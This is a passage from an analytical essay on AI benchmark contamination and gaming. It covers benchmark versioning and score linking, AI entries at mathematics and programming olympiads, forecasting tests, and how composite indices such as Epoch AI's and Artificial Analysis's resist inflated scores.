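Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks than version 1.1 and draws them from 55% more projects. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug in one place finds the same bug elsewhere. Scores on version 1.1 were still well below the maximum, but some leading models had nearly the same score. Eight leading models scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the old version and between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new one.

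Such care takes a lot of time. At 40 hours each, the 150 original tasks took at least 6,000 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person, and Cognition replaced them within five months. SWE-rebench's software has gathered more than 21,000 tasks with far less effort per task. Automated collection makes frequent rotation possible but lets in the kind of faults that ruined Pro.

Even carefully made tests need repairs after release. Terminal-Bench tests models on work at a computer's command line. In May 2026, its maintainers reported changes to 28 tasks. Some had depended on outside software that later changed, and others allowed too little computing power for a valid solution. One task's instructions specified one database language, but its tests checked for another. After the repairs, models passed several tasks that none had solved, so their scores rose without any change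 in the models.

### Joining the old scale to the new one

Replacing a test interrupts the record of scores over time. If the best score was 80% on last year's test and is 45% on this year's, the two numbers don't show whether AI systems improved. This hurts forecasters most, because they need a long record more than a precise ranking. Price statisticians face the same problem when they replace the basket of goods used to measure inflation, and governments can have their own reasons to delay the change, as Argentina's did.

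Linking repairs the break by giving both tests to the same reference models. Suppose these average 72 on the old test, with a standard deviation of 10, and 41 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 8. A later model takes only the new test and scores 49. That is 8 points above the average, or one standard deviation, so its equivalent on the old test is one standard deviation above 72:

$$72 + \frac{10}{8} \times (49 - 41) = 82.$$

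The formula assumes that both tests measure the same ability and that scores on the two tests are related in the same way for later models as for the reference models. It also assumes a straight-line relationship, which can't hold across the full range of scores, because a score of 90 on the new test would correspond to 133 on the old one, where the maximum is 100. Linked scores therefore need a scale with no maximum. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses such a scale, combining many benchmarks to place models from 2023 to 2026 on it.

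Cognition ran eight models on both versions of FrontierCode, so we can try the method on real scores. The seven models other than SWE-2 average 48.3 on version 1.1 and 29.2 on version 2.0, with standard deviations of 4.2 and 10.9. The last column uses these means and standard deviations to convert each version 2.0 score to the version 1.1 scale.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.0 score on the 1.1 scale |
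|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 53.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 47.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 46.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 44.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 46.3 |

The link fits the seven reference models to within about 0.6 points, although a line fitted to so few models will always look rather good. SWE-2 is almost 4 points off the line. It is Cognition's own model, trained while version 1.1 was the company's latest coding benchmark. According to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition made it by training Kimi K3 further. That training added 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, but by the link, a 5.8-point gain on version 1.1 should correspond to a gain of about 15 points on version 2.0.

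Either fitting to the old test or training that helped more with small tasks than with large ones would produce this pattern. Results on Terminal-Bench, which Cognition did not create, suggest the second explanation. SWE-2 had the best score of seven models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 92.8%. On Terminal-Bench 4 it came fourth with 27.3%, far behind GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%. Cognition published all these figures, including the unfavorable ones.

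The Terminal-Bench results also show that models' scores on an old test can be too close together to link to a new one. Six of the seven models scored between 88% and 93% on version 2.1. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra were 1.5 points apart on that version and almost 38 points apart on version 4. No formula can recover that larger difference from the old scores, so organisers have to introduce the new test while the old one still separates the models.

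Inflated old scores cause a different problem. Suppose leaked answers had raised every reference model's old score by 10 points, so that the true average was 62 rather than 72. A new score of 49 should then convert to 72, but the formula still gives 82. The later model's converted score is 10 points too high, even though the leak never helped it. Compared with an early model that scored 50 before the leak, it appears to have gained 32 points instead of 22. Replacing the questions stops the leak, but the converted scores remain permanently inflated.

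An organiser could avoid this by choosing reference models that finished training before the old test was public. But these models may be so weak that they all score close to zero on the new test, which hides the differences between them. The other option is to link the two tests through questions they share, as publishers of school tests often do. These questions have to stay secret throughout, and they are the most likely to leak because they are used the longest.

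Some changes to a test alter what it measures. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to a given level. When it updated its tasks, it acknowledged that this slightly changed what it was estimating, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now number its versions as software developers do. Version 4.0 dropped eight tasks, two because solutions had become public and two because the latest models always solved them, and corrected another 19. The maintainers called it 4.0 rather than 3.1 to warn users that its scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

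### New questions of an old kind

Practice still raises scores on new questions of a familiar type, as it did in the school district, where mathematics scores recovered within three years of the change of test. SWE-bench, Verified, Pro and SWE-rebench all take issues from GitHub and use tests to check the fix, so practice for one should help with the next. Practice material is also plentiful. *SWE-rebench* describes more than 21,000 public tasks, which were meant partly as training data for coding models and come from the same kind of pipeline as the monthly test questions.

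Much of that practice may teach real programming, so a high score on fresh tasks may still reflect skill. To find out whether it does, testers have to change what they ask models to do as well as the specific questions. Lu and colleagues cite METR experiments in which models that scored high on benchmarks of this type often wrote code that passed the automatic tests but that the projects' maintainers would not have accepted.

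## Are live human competitions proof against contamination?

Writing good new questions is expensive, but human competitions already produce them every year. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six new problems for school students each July, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) does the same for young programmers. University teams compete at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), and some of the world's best competitive programmers compete at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. The problem writers want to rank human contestants, so they usually have no stake in how well AI does. They keep the problems secret until a fixed hour, and a model that starts work at that hour can't have trained on them. A score is also easy to interpret, because hundreds of people have attempted the same problems.

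### What a contest result has to satisfy

An AI system's score is comparable with a contestant's only if they worked under similar conditions. The developer has to freeze the model before the problems come out. Otherwise it can try several versions and report only the luckiest, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. A hash commitment to the model's weights, published the day before, would prove that nobody had changed them. The system also has to work within the contestants' time limit and without internet access, since solutions to well-known contests soon appear on forums. Nobody may give it hints or choose among its answers, and the contest's own graders have to mark its work.

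The developer should also disclose how much computing power the system used and how many attempts it made. Emily Riehl, a mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, points out that AI systems often produce many solutions and submit the one they judge best. She compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the strongest answer. Extra attempts can greatly improve the result. If a system writes a correct program once in 100 tries, it has a 1% chance of success with one try, about 40% with 50, and near certainty with 1,000, provided that it can tell which program is right. OpenAI tested its system on the 2024 IOI problems. With the 50 submissions per problem that contestants get, it scored 213 points, an average result. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, enough for gold.

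### Mathematical gold, with few rules

At the 2025 IMO, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the same five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a statement in which OpenAI described two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet. OpenAI announced its score right after the closing ceremony, and Google followed two days later. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* reports that the IMO certified Google's result, but three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers.

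Official marking at the IMO is an elaborate process. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who blogs as vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, explains that the organisers agree a scheme for each problem before the exam, which sets how many points each kind of partial progress earns. Graders called coordinators then settle the marks with the leaders of each country's team. The schemes are confidential. Joseph Myers therefore argued, in a discussion on the forum of the Lean community (2025), that developers who wanted comparable scores should have arranged for coordinators to mark their work well before the exam. (Lean is a programming language for checking proofs.)

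The marking scheme matters most for incomplete proofs, where graders decide how many marks to deduct for a gap. OpenAI published its proofs, and outside readers who worked through some of them found those complete, though oddly written. So the marking is probably not the weakest part of OpenAI's claim.

More worryingly, the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, according to its president, Gregor Dolinar. It could not check how much computing power they used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. This applies to Google's certified score as well. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* quotes a coordinator who says that there were no formal rules for AI entries, and that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark answers on the spot. The coordinator also notes that students' marks are published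 even when they score zero on a problem. A company can keep a poor result to itself, so the announced scores may overrepresent good results.

The procedure was tighter in 2026. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), each announced a perfect 42, AFP reported in GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to reply within a set time. Xiaohongshu says that the rules banned any human intervention and that IMO organisers graded its answers. But the companies still ran their own systems, so compliance with the ban rests on their word.

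The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) went further and wrote rules for a separate AI track in August 2026. According to IOAI (2026), companies had to register beforehand, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. They received three problems at the start of each corresponding student round and had six hours to submit answers. Kaggle scored every entry in the same computing environment. Here too, each organisation ran its own model.

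### Programming contests and the price of a win

Programming contests avoid disputes over marking because a computer runs each program on hidden test cases. They also record how many times each contestant submits. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC finals within the five-hour limit, and that an official ICPC judge evaluated their programs alongside the students'. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last one, which no human team solved, on its ninth submission.

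Google's system solved 10 problems, which would have placed it second among the university teams. Google DeepMind (2025) gives its total time as 677 minutes. This is more than twice the length of the contest because ICPC adds up the time from the start to each correct answer, plus 20 minutes for every earlier wrong submission on that problem. ICPC scheduled its next finals for Dubai in November 2026.

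An OpenAI system played an exhibition match against the human finalists in the algorithm division of the 2026 AtCoder finals. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system had no internet access and ran a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program that scaled up its computing power during the contest.

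OpenAI also sponsored the event, which weakens the usual assumption that organisers have no stake in the outcome. There is no sign that it saw the problems early. After two hours, its system had failed several times on two of the five problems, and it took about three hours to solve the first of these. A model already trained on the problems would probably have solved them faster.

In 2025, an OpenAI system entered an online AI track at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) under the same time and submission limits as the students, and finished behind only five of the 330 contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that OpenAI used a group of general models that it had not trained for the contest.

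A year later, NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 points out of 600, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). The best of the nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as reported in *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026). The team ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants. But the entry was unofficial, and nobody from the IOI supervised it.

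The paper describes in unusual detail how the system won. In each of four rounds, the system wrote 200 programs for a problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and fed the scores back to the model. In the fifth round it wrote 1,000 programs and again submitted ten. In total, it wrote about 1,800 programs per problem, using up to 760 NVIDIA processors. The team describes this as a comparison of systems under equal time limits but with unequal resources.

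This search accounted for most of the difference between an ordinary score and an outstanding one. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the model averaged 304 points when it wrote one program per problem, and 502 after five rounds of ten submissions. The threshold for gold was 438.3. A customer who asks the model for a single program gets something closer to the 304-point result.

Luck also affected the result. After the contest, the team ran its standard method on the same problems five times, and the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest would have lost to Xu. The average was 521.7, so the system was probably better than the best human at these six problems, but a single run could not have established that.

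Keeping the problems secret also did not prevent practice. Ficek and colleagues had collected 22,000 older problems from contests and practice sites to train their models. A small model trained this way (30 billion parameters) scored 48.5% on the 2025 IOI with one program per problem, while NVIDIA's general model (550 billion) scored 45.5%. The small model also improved on two other programming tests, so it had learned more than how to do well in one contest. The team cautions that its findings may not extend beyond competitive programming.

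### Testing released models the next day

MathArena, a project led by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests models as soon as a contest's problems become public. If a model was released before the contest, its developer can't have trained it on the problems. MathArena runs each model several times on every problem, reports the cost, and flags models released after the contest as possibly contaminated. Because MathArena runs the tests itself, a company also can't announce its good scores and withdraw the poor ones.

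Most automated mathematics tests check only a final number, but the USA Mathematical Olympiad requires full written proofs. In March 2025, in its best-known early result, MathArena had human experts grade models' solutions to that year's six problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released days after the contest, earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Some of the same models did well on contests that require only a final answer, so they were evidently reaching correct answers through arguments that a careful reader would reject.

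Four months later, public models were still well short of a medal at the IMO. Riehl reports that none of the five models MathArena tested produced a fully correct solution. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with one, taking the best of its four attempts at each problem. Each of those attempts had won a knockout among 32 solutions, with the model as judge. So even at the IMO, the score depends on how many attempts a model is allowed.

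That finding is now out of date. After the 2026 IMO, the investor Deedy Das gave the six problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported full marks for all four. His test was informal, but the official results from the same exam support the same conclusion.

### New problems that were already online

Even if a contest's problems are kept secret until the day, some may have been on the web for years. In February 2025, MathArena tested models on the first of that year's two AIME papers, which had 15 problems. Some very small models did better than the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos had expected, so he used an AI research tool to search for similar problems online. He found the first problem on Quora, and problems very similar to two others on a mathematics forum.

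The first problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 is b + 7 and 97 is 9b + 7, which equals 9(b + 7) − 56. So b + 7 must divide 56. Only b = 21 and b = 49 work, so the answer is 70. Anyone who has seen this trick before can reuse it in seconds.

The three near-copies among the 15 problems could have added at most 20 percentage points to a model's score. The real effect may have been much smaller, since finding a problem online doesn't show that a model trained on it or needed the help. The discovery still weakens the usual argument that a model must be reasoning because the exam is new. An occasional repeat matters little in a school contest, because few students will have read an obscure forum post, but a language model may have read nearly all such posts.

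Near-copies matter less in contests designed to avoid standard ideas, and full proofs leave more room for mistakes than a three-digit answer does. But problems can be more or less new, and a publication date doesn't show how new they are. A tester would have to search for similar earlier problems, then compare models' scores with and without the contest problems that resemble them. Excluding problems from a 15-problem paper leaves even fewer to judge by.

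### How much six problems can show

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving any problem of IMO standard, and that success on one doesn't affect the others. Its chance of solving at least five out of six is

$$p^6 + 6p^5(1-p).$$

The chance of solving at least five of the six problems is 23% for a model that can solve 60% of such problems, 66% for one that can solve 80%, and 89% for one that can solve 90%. Models of quite different ability could therefore have achieved a score like those of 2025. After five correct solutions out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 36% to over 99%. After six out of six, it still extends down to 54%. Measuring a rate of about 80% with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take 64 problems, or almost eleven years of olympiads.

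Differences in problem difficulty can make a result even less informative. Epoch AI compared the 2025 IMO problems using Evan Chen's personal difficulty ratings. Five were rated between 5 and 25, which is easy to medium by IMO standards, and the sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. Google's and OpenAI's models solved the five and failed on the sixth. But an earlier Google model had solved a problem rated 30 from another contest, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 from the 2024 IMO. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where new ability would have been visible.

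Epoch AI credits the models with reliability, because each submitted a single proof per problem and none of the five contained a logical gap. This was progress on work that a computer can't easily check. The gold medal got most of the attention, but it added little to what people already knew about the hardest problems AI could solve.

In 2026, the maths Olympiad had no problems left that were too hard for the best AI systems. The journalist Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, notes that Xiaohongshu's winning model is the lightest of three versions. The two larger ones can't score above the maximum of 42, even if they are better. When several systems earn full marks because they can solve every problem, the contest is saturated, and keeping the problems secret won't help.

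Vals AI has turned to the IOI because, it argues, leading models are starting to saturate the IMO. The IOI's partial credit leaves more room at the top, since NVIDIA's system dropped almost 65 points. ICPC's timing rules can also separate two systems that solve every problem. But a company can often shorten its time by running more attempts at once on more processors, so ranking such systems by time partly measures hardware.

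All these contests also cover a narrow range of skills. They set short, clearly stated problems that have a known solution and need no outside information. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalls that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". A model's abilities may be distributed differently from a young person's, so a model with a gold medal might be able to help researchers, but we can't tell from the medal.

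### Questions without an answer on file

One way to stay ahead of contamination is to ask about the future. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in 2024, collects hundreds of new questions every two weeks from prediction markets and from regularly updated data on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. Models have to give probabilities before the answers exist. Once an outcome is known, the benchmark calculates a Brier score,

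$$(\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2,$$

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In results from October 2025, the best language model scored 0.101 after an adjustment for question difficulty. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081. Those scores correspond to typical misses of about 32 and 28 percentage points. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

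The answers to forecasting questions can't leak because they don't exist yet, but a model can still copy someone else's forecast. A model that repeats the current market price will score respectably without any judgement of its own, so ForecastBench has to keep track of which models received the market's forecast. A question about the next six months also takes six months to score, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Outcomes also tend to be correlated. One financial crisis could decide dozens of questions at once, so hundreds of questions provide less evidence than their number suggests.

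In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, released under the name First Proof ten questions from their own research that they had solved but not published. They posted encrypted solutions and published the key about a week later. In their preliminary tests, the best public models, given one attempt at each question, solved two of the ten.

Companies then tried the questions with stronger systems. Most of the experts Google DeepMind consulted judged that its research agent Aletheia had solved six, though they disagreed about one. OpenAI thought six of its solutions were probably right, then withdrew one after outside mathematicians found a flaw. Together, the two companies' remaining solutions cover eight of the ten questions. AI systems have since solved famous open problems, so First Proof's first round, from early 2026, is weak evidence of the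 limits of current models.

First Proof also had some of the usual problems of contests. Public models solved two of the questions, but a nearly identical proof of one turned out to exist already, and a sketch of the solution to another question had been on Hairer's website. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had passed text between two models by hand, asked for some proofs to be expanded after experts commented, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. First Proof had set no rules against this, and its organisers did not present the first round as a benchmark. Marking was also harder than at an olympiad, because each answer needed a specialist in its field and the specialists did not always agree on whether a proof was complete.

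## Is a portfolio of indicators harder to game than a single one?

Suppose a portfolio is the unweighted average of ten benchmark scores. A developer who inflates one score by 20 points raises the average by only 2. The inflated score will also stand out if a model's score on each benchmark is usually within 4 points of what its other nine scores predict. A developer who instead inflates all ten scores by 4 points raises the average by 4 without making any score stand out.

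Even adding 15 points to every score would not make any of them stand out. Each score is predicted from the other nine, so when all ten rise together, the predictions rise too. Comparing scores within a portfolio can therefore expose concentrated gaming, which inflates one or two tests, but not diffuse gaming, which inflates them all by similar amounts.

Averaging benchmarks gives a developer less reason to game each one separately. In Frankel and Kartik's formula, a developer inflates a single score by s × g points, where s is the value it places on an extra point and g is its ability to game the test. In an average of n benchmarks, an extra point on any one of them is worth only s/n. If the developer has to game each test separately, it adds s × g/n points to each, so the average of ten tests rises by a tenth as much as a single test would. But if one method raises all the scores with the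 effort of raising one, the average rises by the full s × g, and the portfolio gives no protection. Practice with lettered multiple-choice questions is one such method for tests that share that format. Adding a test in a new format therefore protects an index more than adding another in a format it already includes.

### Rewarding what the index measures

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. In one of their examples, a teacher paid by test results may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. If an important task can't be measured at all, the best bonus for the measured ones may be zero.

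This result holds only if the tasks compete for the employee's effort, the employer cares enough about the unmeasured task, and the employee is willing to do some work without a bonus. If effort on one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task helps both. For AI, the theory supports broad indices, which leave fewer unmeasured model abilities for developers to neglect. The theory also applies to developers who don't cheat. A company that truly improves its model's coding at the expense of its reliability will rise in an index that ignores reliability.

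An organiser could also hide the weights, which Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) examined in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. In the version Truong and colleagues describe, the organiser announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, which encourages the developer to spread its effort.

Suppose an index averages coding and mathematics scores, and a developer has four months to improve its model. Each month of work adds 10 points to the coding score or 8 to the mathematics score. If the weights are equal and published, the developer spends all its time on coding and gains 40 points there, raising the index by 20. If instead a secret coin toss puts all the weight on one subject, working only on coding raises the index by either 40 points or nothing, while splitting the time so that both scores rise equally guarantees a gain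 of 17.8. A developer that strongly dislikes risk will split its time, but one that cares only about the average result will still choose coding, which gains 20 points on average.

Hidden weights therefore help only if the developer is risk-averse and knows better than the organiser which subject is easier to improve. If the organiser knew too, it could cancel the advantage of coding by publishing weights of 44% for coding and 56% for mathematics. Ederer, Holden and Meyer found that hidden weights produce more balanced effort but expose the developer to more risk. Hidden weights tend to work better than published ones when the organiser needs good results on both tasks and the developer has only a weak preference between them.

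The model treats effort as productive. If the effort goes into gaming instead, hiding the weights can backfire by spreading the gaming across indicators, which makes it harder to detect. In the example, if the weights were published, the coding score would be 40 points too high and the mathematics score would be normal. After the coin toss, both scores would be 17.8 points too high, so comparing them would reveal nothing wrong.

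### An index with weights set by hand

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the weights for its Intelligence Index in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 of the index, current since November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four categories that count for 25% each.

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Multi-week business projects | 15% |
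| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across several office applications | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work at the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
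| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

Twenty extra points on FrontierCode add 3 points to the index, but the same gain on GDP.pdf adds only 1, so a developer can easily see which gains would raise the index most. It may also not have to game each of the nine evaluations separately. FrontierCode and the two Terminal-Bench tests make up 40% of the index, and practice at writing code and running commands could raise all three scores.

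Artificial Analysis quickly replaces components by hand when they stop being informative. In January 2026, it dropped LiveCodeBench and two other tests. In September, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. By then, the best model had scored 95.45%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. In October, Artificial Analysis removed four more tests. Of the ten evaluations in the January version, only AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Terminal-Bench remain, all in newer versions.

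Replacing tests this quickly leaves developers little time to tune a model to any one of them, but index values from January and November 2026 aren't comparable.

A single total also hides uneven ability. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. The total is therefore a poor guide for a buyer who wants help with physics.

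### An index that estimates its own weights

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no weights set by hand. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a curve,

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}},$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

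For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Because its slope is steeper, ARC-AGI separates models near this level much better and has more influence on their estimated scores. If the two benchmarks were equally noisy, Epoch AI's formula would give ARC-AGI almost seven times WeirdML's weight for a model at that level.

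A benchmark's weight also changes from model to model. If a model is expected to score 95% on a benchmark, its result carries only about a fifth to a quarter of the weight it would carry for a model expected to score 50%. A saturated benchmark therefore has less influence on the estimates of new models, even if no one removes it. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, that are used to rate 264 models. GSM8K and MMLU still help to rate older models.

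Epoch AI also corrects for errors in some component benchmarks. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1-3, so it divides scores on that version by 0.57, which turns 40% into about 70%. If a model has also been tested on the second version, Epoch AI uses only the new score.

None of this removes gaming, but the statistical fit can correct for some of it. If every developer inflated its scores on the same benchmark equally, the fit would mostly estimate that the benchmark is easier, and the capability estimates would hardly change. If only some developers did so, scores on that benchmark would scatter more, and the fit would give it less weight. But if newer models have inflated scores on most benchmarks, the fit can't correct for this and will overestimate their capability.

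Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimise for benchmarks and that the index may then overrate their models. It says developers of open-weight models may optimise more aggressively. If so, closed models are further ahead of open ones than the index shows.

Related tests can gain too much influence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the index, points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves practically doubles its weight, although the questions stay the same. The current list contains two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld, a test of computer use. Practice for one version probably helps with the other, though they aren't exact halves of one test.

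### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, a pattern that psychologists also find in human intelligence tests.

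Some of this agreement comes from mixing old and new models. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so benchmarks with results from many years tend to correlate with each other. The correlations may well be lower among models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones a customer chooses between.

High correlation makes concentrated gaming easier to detect, because the other scores then predict each score more accurately. But it also means that each additional test contributes less new information. If n tests all correlate with one another at ρ, they contain about as much separate information as

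$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated tests. The table applies this to ten tests and treats Epoch AI's 0.73 as an ordinary correlation. It assumes that models' scores on each test have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Correlation between tests | Typical error in predicting one score from the other nine | Size of a 20-point inflation, in typical errors | Equivalent number of unrelated tests |
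|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 13.1 points | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.73 | 8.2 points | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 5.0 points | 4.0 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.73, the other nine scores explain about 70% of the variance in the tenth, close to the 71% that Ho and colleagues' fit explains on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Typical prediction errors are therefore probably nearer 8 points than the 4 assumed at the start, which makes a 20-point inflation harder to spot. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 7 in 1,000 honest scores will be at least 20 points above their predictions. An index with 100 models and ten tests has 1,000 scores, so an investigator would have several false alarms to check.

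Honest specialisation can produce the same pattern of scores as gaming. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which asks models to interpret images. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic had put more work into coding. An unexpectedly high score identifies a benchmark to investigate, but only an audit test or the training data can show whether the model has the ability.

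Averaging seems to remove some of the noise in individual benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested how well their capability estimates predicted METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete. The estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. The median was 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that shared enough models with METR's data. Six benchmarks did better than the estimates, but each of those comparisons covered at most 13 models. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper.

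Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two possible explanations for the correlations between benchmark scores, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer who improves it raises all the scores. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do everything. Both explanations predict the finding that one statistical component accounts for about half the variance in the scores. A second, weaker component separates most other models from Claude models, which are strong at computer tasks and weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent case.

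If developers raise each score through separate work, the scores can rise together because developers are preparing for every well-known test. High correlations then aren't evidence that the gains will extend to anything else. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill and checking whether it correlates with the rest. However, it is hard to know which skills are unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

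### One benchmark and most of a lead

In July 2026, a German consortium reported on Soofi S, an open model for German and English, in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares Soofi S with 16 other models and summarises the results in a Capability Index with five equal parts: code, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, an English average and a German average. Each part is a model's score divided by the best score of any model in the comparison.

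The training data turned out to include rephrased GPQA Diamond questions. The developers reported that the model's score on the benchmark had risen gradually during training, from 32.3% to 43.4%, and that their monitoring had missed the problem. That rise is 22 more correct answers on a test of 198 questions.

The most informative comparison is with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, so differences in their scores should come mainly from the training data. Nemotron scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, and the best model in the detailed results scored 50.0%. Relative to that best score, Soofi S had 86.8% and Nemotron 67.6%, a difference of 19.2 points. GPQA Diamond has 20% of the index's weight, so it added 3.8 points to Soofi S's lead. The published scores put the lead on the whole index at about 5.6 points, so GPQA Diamond accounted for nearly 70% of it.

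Equal weights limit how far one score can move an index, but they don't limit how much of the difference between two models comes from that score. Soofi S and Nemotron were within about 5 points of each other on each of the other four parts after the same adjustment, so most of the lead came from the large gap on GPQA Diamond. If they had tied on that benchmark, the lead would have been about 1.8 points. GPQA Diamond also affected the English average, where Soofi S's lead over Nemotron fell from 1.8 points to 0.6 without that benchmark and a group of held-out tests.

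A comparison with the other scores would probably not have exposed the problem. Ministral 3 14B and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same English average as Soofi S, and they scored 40.9% and 35.9% on GPQA Diamond. Soofi S scored 5 points above their midpoint, but those two models were also 5 points apart. Its 9.6-point lead over Nemotron on GPQA Diamond was unusually large, but it led by more than 15 points on two sets of competition mathematics problems and on a test of German, the language the project was meant to improve. An investigator could have listed GPQA Diamond as one of several scores to check, but would then have needed the training data to find the cause. Droste and colleagues document each source of that data, which few developers of leading models do.

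### An outside measure of economic growth

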